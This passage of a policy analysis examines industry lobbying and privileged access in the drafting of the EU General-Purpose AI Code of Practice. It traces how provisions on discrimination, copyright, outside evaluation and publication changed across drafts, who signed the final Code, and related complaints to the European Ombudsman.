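On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two of the groups behind the count of DMA workshop registrations, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the drafting. They interviewed participants and obtained confidential lobbying papers by Google, Microsoft and Meta. The papers mainly show what changes the companies wanted in the text, while the investigation's new information about access comes mostly from the interviews.

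The reported list of organisations invited to the provider workshops included 15 US companies, nearly half of the total, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some European developers, such as France's Mistral AI, were also invited. About 350 other organisations taking part in the drafting were not invited to these workshops.

The most serious finding is that participants had not received any minutes by April, according to sources who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. Before the first workshop, the AI Office had promised high-level minutes to all plenary participants, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Eight weeks after the workshop, the Commission was still writing that it would share them. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard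 but not who said it, so minutes would not have exposed any one company but would have shown everyone else which arguments the chairs were hearing.

The sources are anonymous, but the AI Office could easily disprove the allegation by producing the minutes and showing when it sent them out. If the allegation is true, it matters more than who was invited, because outside experts could not correct a false technical claim they had never heard. Business users had the same difficulty with the private talks on the DMA.

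The larger meetings gave participants little chance to make up for this. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, although sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves, and Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said there was no chat function and that people could react to speakers only with emojis.

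The European Commission gives a more favourable account, saying that participants in the November working groups gave spoken feedback, asked the chairs questions and answered polls. Both accounts may be accurate, since participants could apply for a speaking slot, but they sometimes had to apply before seeing the document they wanted to discuss.

Participants also struggled to find allies who could have shared the reading and voted for the same questions. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards.

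Deadlines were hardest on small organisations, which often had one or two people following the whole process. The Commission had told participants to expect the third draft in the week of 17 February. It arrived on 11 March without warning, so anyone who had set aside time in February had to find time again in March. In a private complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, the writers' council called the procedure "rushed" and "highly inappropriate".

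Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. In March the chairs were planning extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry, to allow "even more targeted interactions", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Van der Geest said civil society got one workshop, at the end, where officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible. She concluded that the organisers saw civil society's input as "secondary at best".

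### How far to trust the investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl campaign against corporate influence and wanted a stricter Code. The participants they quote came from outside the model companies, and most were unhappy with the third draft, which gave them a reason to blame the process. None of them describes what was said in a provider workshop, and an invitation list does not show which companies attended or how hard they pressed the chairs.

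Still, several critics spoke under their own names about things they had experienced, such as the muted microphones and the missing list of participants. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that two of the council's representatives talked to the investigators. This shows that the interviews took place, but it is not a second source for the complaints.

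The investigation also quotes a less critical view from Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain. He said the arrangements could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office included civil society, which the AI Act did not require, and gave model providers direct access.

The findings on access are therefore fairly solid, especially where the Commission's own notices support them. The investigation's larger claim, that this access helped the companies weaken the Code, depends on comparing the companies' requests with the drafts.

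### The closed final phase

After comments closed on 30 March, the chairs worked on the final text in private. This phase lasted more than three months, longer than the gap between any two drafts.

On 10 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* that the Commission was holding bilateral discussions that week to secure leading AI companies' support. The companies were still "in the dark" about the copyright parts, which suggests that they knew something about the rest. Bertuzzi expected model developers to receive a final draft in the first week of July.

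Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a stronger accusation on 30 June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit.

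A company that sees a late draft first has an advantage because its lawyers can find the sentence that would cost it the most and ask for a change while the chairs are still editing. Groups that see the text only after publication can complain, but the Commission would have to reopen it to make any changes.

The evidence for exclusive access is thin. Nemitz and Oueslati do not name the companies or say when they received the text. Bertuzzi's report supports the claim about private meetings but only partly supports the claim about the draft, since the companies had apparently not seen the copyright parts three weeks earlier. Gardhouse and colleagues also mention concerns about privileged access for US providers, but Oueslati co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

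Some outsiders learned about late changes before publication. On 4 July, six days before the Code came out, the European Writers' Council and other groups protested about a Commission presentation which, they said, showed that provisions on public transparency had been removed. The Council's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists The Future Society and Pour Demain among the first signatories of the protest. The list also shows how few public critics there were, so articles that make the same charge may rely on the same groups.

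Companies and the US government both put pressure on the Commission. The US mission to the EU sent it a letter pushing back against the Code, Euronews (2025) reported. If officials made concessions in the final months, they may have been responding to the US government as much as to companies such as Google.

Late talks also have an innocent explanation. Signing is voluntary, so officials who want to know whether a company will sign practically have to discuss the text with it. But this also gives companies leverage. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had started to measure the Code's success by how many big technology companies signed, so companies could dilute it by threatening to stay out. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without those signatures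 the Code would be "a joke", and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get them.

Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was in a stronger position than it realised, because companies that refused to sign would still have to comply with the AI Act. By March 2026, 24 model providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They may have signed because the Code was softened to please them, or because signing was the easiest way to comply, despite their loud complaints.

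### Why Reporters Without Borders left and others stayed

Civil society groups had no comparable threat to make, but Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, still announced its withdrawal from the negotiations on 2 April 2025. It cited a lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*.

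Its main objection was to the third draft. Eunews' *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025) reported that the group's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information. The group had raised deepfakes and propaganda during the talks and felt that nobody had listened. It did not want to be the "useful idiots" whose presence made the process look balanced.

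The group lost little formal influence by withdrawing, because written comments had closed three days earlier, but the withdrawal did attract attention. In May the French Senate's *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) noted "widespread discontent" and that some participants had left. The opinion, from the Senate's European affairs committee, asked the Commission to bring everyone back together.

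Other groups had similar complaints but stayed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that civil society's participation let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might weaken even the minimum protections. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, acknowledged the chairs' efforts but criticised the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights and child protection.

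Staying and leaving are both reasonable responses to the same lack of leverage, which makes attendance figures hard to interpret. Some of the hundreds of organisations that took part may have been dissatisfied with the process. Reporters Without Borders might have left a fair process that rejected its proposals, so its departure does not prove that industry controlled the drafting.

### The companies' complaint

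At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Corporate Europe Observatory says only a superficial reading could support this claim.

Google was right about the headcount. The list for the provider workshops had slightly more than 30 organisations, about 8% of the nearly 400 that the AI Office had approved for the whole process. Developers could easily be outvoted in meetings where votes decided which questions the chairs answered. But the chairs decided the text of the Code without a participant vote, and a workshop with about 30 invited organisations offers a much better chance of persuading them than an online plenary with hundreds of muted participants. The other 350 organisations included business associations and academics as well as campaigners, so they were not a united opposition.

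Some in industry objected to how the code was being drafted. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an early 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". That description is loose, since the AI Office had chosen independent experts to lead the groups.

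Twelve digital industry associations called the third draft an "encouraging" but insufficient step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. When the final Code came out, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, complained in *AI Act* (2025) of "major delays and missed deadlines" and a disproportionate burden on providers. It agreed with the writers' council about the delays, but a company with a large policy team can cope with a draft that arrives three weeks late more easily than an association with one person working on the subject.

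### Why the AI Office met providers separately

The AI Office argued that model providers should be able to discuss the Code's content directly with the people writing it because they are its main addressees. Article 56 lends this some support, since it gives providers a slightly stronger role. The chairs planned to ask guiding questions, such as about what the companies had written in the consultation. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs listed the provider workshops as one of three sources of feedback, along with the written survey and the working groups.

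Such meetings have practical advantages. Few people outside the companies know how they train and test their largest models, and engineers may speak more freely about failures without hundreds of strangers listening. Providers are also rivals, so Mistral AI might have contradicted Google if Google had exaggerated the cost of a measure, although all providers would gain from lighter duties.

These are reasons for giving providers a meeting, but they do not explain why civil society had to wait until the last round for one, or why the other participants should not have read the minutes.

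### Praise from outside observers

*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), an expert comment from the London think tank Chatham House, praised the drafting as a "transparent, inclusive process" from which other countries could learn. It also reported the accusation of privileged access, and noted that some who welcomed the openness had found the speed and the technical knowledge required to be barriers. It proposed that the AI Office and the chairs publish a report on the lessons, including which meetings should be open and how to keep a broad consultation from becoming overcrowded.

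Even Nemitz and Oueslati called the drafting process "unparalleled" and its inclusiveness a core innovation. They noted that providers had "a special seat at the table" from the start, but they were angry mainly about the end of the drafting, when they thought the Commission was putting a few companies ahead of 1,000 participants.

In an August 2025 reply to the French Senate, the European Commission (2025) defended the process, describing the Code as a compromise shaped by more than a thousand stakeholders and saying the experts had carefully analysed everyone's comments. It added that it had passed the Senate's opinion to the experts before they finished, so the chairs received the Senate's views as well as companies' during the closed phase. The letter does not mention the provider workshops or the talks in June.

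Openness on this scale is unusual, and it left critics a public record of three drafts to use. The praise is mostly for how many people could take part, but critics object that a small number of participants could do more than the rest.

### The later code on AI-generated content

After the Code came out, the human rights group WITNESS urged the Commission, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, to move away from the "closed-doors process conducted with industry". The Commission had a chance to do so soon after, in September 2025, when it began work on a second code under the AI Act, about marking and labelling AI-generated content. This code helps companies make AI output detectable by machines, and helps those who publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts to disclose them.

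Independent experts again drafted the code through three rounds of consultation, but on a smaller scale. Six experts led the work and more than 187 participants took part, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026.

The first workshops, on 17 and 18 November 2025, put AI providers, makers of detection tools, industry associations, civil society groups and researchers in the same sessions. The European Commission then published the minutes of all three meetings and a list of participants, which anyone can download from its *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025).

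Later rounds seem to have followed the same pattern. Providers, other companies, civil society and academics joined the final discussions in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act*. For the second draft, the European Commission (2026) drew on a written survey and five meetings and workshops in January, but it did not break down attendance at each. The Commission's accounts of this code mention no regular series of provider workshops like the one in 2024 and 2025, though one of the January sessions could have been for providers alone, and companies could have met officials privately.

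The AI Office planned to deal with companies separately once the code was finished, through information sessions and guidance on how to sign. That is much less worrying than private meetings about a draft, because the companies could no longer change the text.

The AI Office may have learned from the earlier criticism, but it was also easier for regulated companies and other participants to draft the later code together. There were far fewer participants, and the code's duties fall on a wide range of organisations, including publishers, so the line between the regulated and everyone else was less clear. The code also depended less on the support of a few American developers. An update of the general-purpose Code would be a harder test of whether the AI Office has learned, because the Commission would again want those developers to sign.

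## How the text of the Code changed from draft to draft

Private meetings with the chairs are evidence of capture only if they changed what AI companies have to do. Anyone can look for such changes in the Code by comparing its three drafts with the final text. In the second and third drafts, the chairs also explained in notes many of their changes to the safety measures.

The table below follows five provisions from the second draft to the final Code. The second draft added much more detail than the first. A safety framework is a company's general plan for managing systemic risks, and a model report describes how the company applied that plan to a particular model.

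| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of five risks that every signatory must assess | On a list of other risks, to be assessed only under certain conditions | Not one of the four compulsory risks, but an example to consider when looking for others |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | Reasonable efforts to get assurances from the supplier or examine samples | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No such measure |
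| Copyright-infringing outputs | "Best efforts" to prevent the training flaw that causes them | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of repeated infringement | "Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent infringement |
| Outside evaluation before release | For some risks, if the model may add new dangers or the company lacks expertise | For all identified systemic risks, unless the model is similar in safety to one already on the market | Much the same as the third draft |
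| Publication of safety documents | Publish the framework and model reports, with redactions | Publish them, or summaries of the reports, where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce risk |

### What the companies asked for

Much of what outsiders know about the companies' requests comes from the confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained. In papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof" by making companies show that they had complied. In another confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The employers' federation Business Europe told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI that copyright was the "make or break" chapter.

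The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* in the German parliament's lobbying register listed more demands. It opposed compulsory third-party risk assessments, called the publication duties excessive and proposed limiting copyright checks to "reasonable efforts". A shorter German paper in the same register, *AI Act Code of Practice*, made similar points but exaggerated one by objecting to compulsory outside assessments at every step of AI development, which none of the drafts required.

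European industry also objected. *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), called the reporting duties costly, especially for companies that use AI in industry. Agence Europe reported that the twelve digital associations that found the third draft encouraging thought its reporting obligations were still too cumbersome.

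| Provision | Requests from industry | Requests from others | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Make it an optional risk | Cover more kinds of discrimination | Towards industry in the third draft, with little change after that |
| Third-party datasets | Limit the checks | Disclose which works companies used for training | Towards industry twice |
| Infringing outputs | Keep the Code within existing copyright law | Stronger protection for authors | Towards industry, then back |
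| Outside evaluation | No compulsory evaluation | Compulsory testing before release | Mostly against industry, with more exemptions |
| Publication | Fewer and less detailed reports | Keep public reports | Towards industry at each stage, but the duty survived |

### Discrimination as a systemic risk

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside others such as cyberattacks and loss of control over powerful models, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. The worry is that one biased model can affect many decisions. If several banks built their loan software on the same model, for example, its bias against one ethnic group could affect lending at all of them.

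In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, asked the chairs to drop the word "large-scale", because companies might neglect discrimination against small minorities. It also objected to the word "illegal", because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to AI.

The chairs kept both limits. Their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. Signatories only had to consider the risks on another list, including invasions of privacy and child sexual abuse material.

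Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft used identical words to argue that discrimination should move to the optional list. The chairs moved it there in the third draft.

The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, or that both copied a third party's text, such as a trade association's. It is not evidence of why the chairs agreed. The papers went to governments, and it is unclear whether the chairs ever read them.

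Calling the risks on the other list "optional" is also a slight exaggeration. Under the third draft, a signatory had to assess any of them that was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But as Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 pointed out, the companies would decide what was foreseeable. The chairs also kept discriminatory bias on a list of model tendencies that could lead to systemic risks.

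The final Code kept the third draft's four compulsory risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives non-discrimination as an example. A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can take the matter no further if it concludes that its model's bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities. The final text gave Google and Microsoft most of what they wanted.

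### Did lobbying cause the change?

The companies were responding to the second draft, and the change they wanted appeared in the third. This timing is consistent with industry influence, but there are other explanations, some of them strong.

The best reason for removing discrimination from the Code's list of systemic risks is that Article 3 of the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination doesn't fit this definition well, because much simpler software can also reject loan applicants unfairly. The chairs gave this reason in the third draft, which the European Commission published with their notes. They wrote that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as EU data protection law, were better suited to address them.

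CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this a narrow interpretation. It pointed to Recital 110 of the AI Act, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks general-purpose models could pose. A recital helps interpret a law but does not create duties, so the chairs could reasonably have decided either way.

The definition cannot fully explain the timing, because it was the same in November, when the chairs included discrimination, as in March, when they removed it. The chairs had warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had not yet dealt with some of the parts they left unchanged, so they may simply have reconsidered it later. The AI Office also said in a note added to that draft that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign, and that parts of the list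 might belong in its own guidelines. So officials were already unsure about the list before the companies responded to the draft.

The Commission's wish to simplify EU rules could also have influenced the chairs, who relied on its AI Office for legal advice. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, so the effect of this wish is hard to separate from the effect of lobbying. The wish to simplify also doesn't explain why the chairs dropped discrimination from the compulsory list while making outside evaluation stricter.

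By then, the US government was also publicly applying pressure. At the same summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill" the technology, and that month the Trump administration threatened tariffs over European taxes and fines on American technology companies. The US mission's letter against the Code, which Euronews reported at the end of April, came too late to affect the third draft but could have affected the final text.

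EU governments may have passed on the companies' request, since they received the Google and Microsoft papers and met the chairs through the AI Board. There is no public record of any government asking for the change.

Lobbying therefore probably helped, but the chairs had a respectable legal reason to make the change without it. Minutes of the provider workshops or the chairs' working notes might show which mattered more. On the public evidence, the discrimination case meets part of the standard of proof for capture. The companies acted deliberately and got the result they wanted, but it remains uncertain whether their lobbying caused it.

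### Copyright

The copyright changes are harder to explain because the chairs gave few reasons for them. In the third draft, they wrote only that they had kept the core of the earlier drafts in a simpler and clearer form.

AI companies often train models on datasets of text or images that someone else has gathered. The second draft required signatories to make reasonable efforts to get assurances from the supplier of a private dataset about the copyright status of its contents and whether the supplier had obtained them lawfully. If the assurances were insufficient, as they often would be with a public dataset, the signatory had to study the dataset's description and check random samples.

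The third draft reduced the check on third-party datasets to whether the supplier's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. A crawler could obey the file on a piracy site and still collect thousands of stolen books. The non-profit Open Future warned that many ways of collecting data, including downloading pirated books, would fall outside the Code. The final Code has no measure on third-party datasets. Companies still have to follow copyright law, but a signatory no longer has to show that it checked where a purchased dataset came from.

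This is the clearest case of a provision moving steadily towards industry's position, but Corporate Europe Observatory somewhat overstated the changes in the third draft. It presented "reasonable efforts" on datasets as a concession, although the second draft had already asked for "reasonable and proportionate efforts". It also wrote that a ban on copyright-infringing uses had become a duty to make reasonable efforts, although the chairs kept the ban, which companies must include in their terms of use, and exempted only open-source models.

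The real concession on infringing outputs was in a separate measure on overfitting, which is when a model memorises parts of its training data, such as a page from a novel, and reproduces them almost exactly. In the second draft, signatories promised "best efforts" to prevent overfitting. In the third, they promised only "reasonable efforts" to keep a model from memorising so much that it "repeatedly" produced infringing outputs.

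The final Code made the copyright duties stricter again. Signatories must use technical safeguards to prevent infringing outputs, whether or not the infringement is repeated. The third draft had asked for "best efforts" to identify and comply with machine-readable objections other than robots.txt, but the chairs made this a requirement in the final text. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* had called for a weaker duty based on reasonable efforts. The final requirement, though, covers only the protocols that qualify under the Code.

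Authors' groups were still dissatisfied. Initiative Urheberrecht, the German alliance of authors and artists, objected in its *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice vom 10.7.2025* (2025) that companies only had to describe their training data in general terms, such as "web crawling" or "text". Authors want to know which works a company used, because otherwise they cannot tell whether it respected their objections to the use of their works. Part of this complaint is about the AI Act, which requires only a summary of the training content. The AI Office sets the format of that summary in a separate template.

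### Outside evaluation

The chairs received conflicting advice about whether independent experts should test models before release. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they explained that model providers considered the evaluation industry too immature and feared that compulsory tests would become an approval system in practice. Other participants wanted compulsory testing.

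The second draft compromised on outside risk assessments. A company needed one only if it could not show that its model added no new danger compared with models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. It could also disagree with the assessors, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its model report.

The third draft made outside assessment the default for every systemic risk a company identified. Confidence in its own staff no longer excused a company from it. A company that could not find a qualified assessor had to count the missing assessment as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model.

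Companies got several concessions in return. They did not need an outside assessment for a model that was similar in safety to an existing one, or for one derived from a model that had already passed. The duty did not apply until November 2025, and companies could reject assessors who would not agree to protect confidential information. Some of these concessions make practical sense, because repeating every test after a minor update would take up time that evaluators could spend on a new model.

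The final Code kept the basic rule despite opposition in the lobby papers. Independent evaluators must also get free access to models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards, so that they can look for dangers the company missed.

### Publication

The chairs wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had revised the publication duty "following provider feedback that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome". Providers had also argued that the duty went beyond the AI Act. The chairs allowed companies to remove sensitive commercial information if the loss to society was small, and to publish shorter documents known as model cards instead of a summarised report.

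In the third draft, companies had to publish documents only where necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks. The chairs said they made the change "to better align with the AI Act", which was also the companies' argument. The chairs acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, so companies could almost certainly have met the earlier duty.

Groups that protested in early July said the provision had then disappeared from the text. The final Code does require companies to publish summaries, but again only where necessary. The company first judges what is necessary, although the AI Office receives the full documents and can disagree.

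The evidence of industry influence is stronger here than in the discrimination case, but it is harder to tell whether the public lost. Publishing a full report might help an attacker get around a model's safeguards, and the AI Office can still use the details withheld from the public. Outside researchers lose the most because they cannot check a company's safety claims without knowing how it tested the model.

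### Requests the chairs refused or granted for other reasons

Some changes went against industry. In the third draft, the chairs increased the time that companies must keep records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36, after participants called the shorter period insufficient. They added deadlines for reporting incidents, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also asked all signatories not to retaliate against workers who report risks to the AI Office. Participants had asked the chairs to include companies with fewer than 50 workers, which the EU's whistleblower directive does not cover.

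Elsewhere, the chairs gave the companies what they wanted but had their own reason. The second draft contained many performance indicators, such as the percentage of risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* said these would create "perverse incentives". The chairs removed them all from the third draft, writing that several were vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means hitting a target without achieving its purpose. One indicator counted the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's full abilities, and a company could increase those hours without learning anything about the model. Here the companies' criticism may have been legitimate expert advice, and the public probably lost little.

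Members of the European Parliament say they also secured some provisions at the end of the drafting. Eight current and former members had written to Virkkunen to express "great concern" about the third draft, including its treatment of discrimination. Some late changes match what critics had demanded, such as keeping the publication duty. But politicians have reasons to claim credit, and civil society groups were demanding similar things. The members' claim needs the same proof as a claim that Google or Microsoft caused a change.

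When the Code came out, the German digital association Bitkom said it was simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but that the testing duties were extensive and vague (Bitkom, 2025). Over successive drafts, the Code became easier for companies to follow and lost some important duties, but kept its main testing requirements.

### The threat not to sign

The companies had leverage because the Code was voluntary and they could make it look like a failure by not signing. An ordinary law would have applied to them whether or not they supported it.

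A company that refused to sign the Code would have to prove its compliance with the AI Act by other means, so the strength of its threat to refuse depended on how hard that would be. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that it would take much more work than following the Code. They also suggested that American courts might treat a refusal to sign as evidence of negligence if a model later caused harm, although no court had yet ruled this way.

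They thought companies were following a familiar strategy of complaining about a rule and then complying with it. Google once said it could not handle Europeans' requests to remove personal information, but it now deletes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers have repeatedly called new emissions limits impossible and then met them. A company's claim that it cannot comply with a measure is therefore weak evidence that the measure is unworkable.

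A threat not to sign also has to be conditional to give a company leverage. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and that Google had cast doubt on its own participation. Nemitz and Oueslati described Meta's position as a flat refusal. If they were right, the chairs had little to gain from concessions to Meta and much more to gain from satisfying Google, which was still undecided.

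### Who signed

Meta refused to sign the final Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The company had made similar objections to the second draft.

Google signed but warned that the Code and the AI Act could slow down AI in Europe, and it was still concerned about copyright and trade secrets. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI were also among the 24 signatories.

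Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, criticised the copyright rules as overreach. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, although Chinese developers make some of the most widely used open models.

The list is weak evidence about whether the chairs conceded too much. Google signed a text with stricter rules on infringing outputs and copyright objections than the third draft, so the threat of refusal did not force the chairs to give way on everything. But the final Code no longer included the dataset checks that Google had opposed, and nobody outside the company can know whether it would have signed with them.

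### Working out what the Code means

The signatories still had influence after the text was final. The Commission said that if a signatory had not carried out all its commitments during the first year, it would not treat that alone as a breach and would work with the company in good faith. This was a sensible way to introduce new procedures, but it also gave companies a year to discuss with officials what full compliance would require. That period ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

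The AI Office also set up a signatory taskforce, which it chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently. Signatories can use it to discuss practical problems and comment on planned guidance. The AI Office and the companies still have to settle what many of the Code's terms mean in practice, including which safeguards against infringing outputs are "appropriate and proportionate", when two models are similar enough in safety to skip an outside evaluation, and when publication is necessary.

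A lenient answer to any of these questions could help a company as much as a change in the drafts, and it would be harder to detect because the wording of the Code would stay the same. Authors and civil society groups could respond to the drafts, but they are not members of the taskforce. Unless the AI Office publishes the interpretations it reaches with signatories, outsiders will have no text to compare.

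## Complaints to the European Ombudsman about the Code and AI standards

Anyone who thinks the Commission has been too accommodating to companies can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In 2025, campaigners and a member of the European Parliament made three complaints about how the Commission was applying the AI Act. One was about consultants who helped with drafting the Code, another was about an exemption in the Code for energy data, and the third was about secrecy in JTC 21, the committee that writes AI standards.

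### What the Ombudsman can examine

The Ombudsman, currently Teresa Anjinho, investigates maladministration, which occurs when an institution fails to follow a rule or principle that binds it, for example by breaking the law, treating someone unfairly or withholding information without good reason. She can investigate the Commission, but not AI companies or private standards bodies.

The European Ombudsman can see much more than other outsiders. Her letter opening the standards case in September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions for the Commission and listed documents she wanted to inspect, including any interim reviews of the draft standards and the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members. If the Commission considers a document confidential, she can read it but may not show it to the complainant without the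 Commission's agreement.

If the European Ombudsman finds maladministration, she can recommend a remedy and, if the institution refuses it, report the refusal to the European Parliament. She can't annul a decision, fine anyone or rewrite a code.

A finding of no maladministration also does not rule out capture. Suppose a company persuades JTC 21 to adopt an easy safety test, and Commission officials follow the proper procedure and approve it in good faith. The Ombudsman could rightly find no maladministration, even if the company had deliberately obtained a rule that was worse for the public. To assess the Commission's conduct, the Ombudsman need not decide which test served the public better or whether the company's request led to the choice.

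Maladministration can also occur without capture. After three inquiries into how the Commission had prepared legislative proposals on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling, the European Ombudsman decided that the Commission's procedural shortcomings together amounted to maladministration, and made two recommendations. Such a finding establishes that officials applied their own rules badly, but not that an industry got them to do it.

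### The consultants who supported the drafting

The chairs wrote the Code, but the AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the Ombudsman, alleging that both consultancies had a direct commercial interest in the rules.

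Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to introduce the generative AI tool Copilot in French companies. It received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. CEPS has technology companies among its paying members.

The campaigners relied on the Commission's tender specifications, which excluded bidders with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". They argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest. They could also point to a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman warned about giving policy-related contracts to companies with a stake in the market they were advising on.

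However, a business tie counts as a conflict of interest under the tender's wording only if it could affect the work, which depends on what the contractor did. A consultant who only scheduled meetings had little chance to influence the Code, but one who summarised hundreds of comments for the chairs could have made some arguments look more important than others, perhaps without meaning to.

It is also unclear whether the consultancies would gain more from light rules or complicated ones. Wavestone might sell more Copilot projects if the rules for Microsoft were light, but consultancies also make money by helping clients comply with complicated rules. Kroet's report of the complaint does not mention any measure that a consultant weakened.

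The campaigners did not need to prove that kind of harm to have a valid complaint. The tender's phrase "may negatively affect" covers possible as well as actual harm, so the Ombudsman could have asked whether officials had examined the ties before awarding the contract and what they had concluded. If they never checked, that could be maladministration even if the consultants' work was faultless.

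Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups publicly criticised the consultants' ties at the end of April and went to the Ombudsman after the Commission, by their account, failed to respond. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint, so it is unclear whether she thought the ties were harmless. In spring 2026 she said that her office had three ongoing inquiries about AI, which are listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Two were about the other complaints described here, and the third was about outside experts who use AI to assess applications for EU funding. The complaint about the consultants was not among them, so she had either closed it by then or never opened an inquiry.

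She has since received a similar complaint about an individual adviser. According to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), four civil society organisations alleged a conflict of interest in the Commission's appointment of a Special Envoy for Industrial AI. That case depends on the EU's staff regulations and the Commission's rules on special advisers, whereas the consultants' complaint relied on the conditions of a tender.

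### Energy data and the limits of the Code

The complaint about energy data compares the Code directly with the AI Act. In July 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout the legislative process, criticised the final Code, saying an exemption let companies avoid disclosing energy data. He urged the Commission to fix this when it assessed whether the Code was adequate, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*. The Commission found the Code adequate a few days later.

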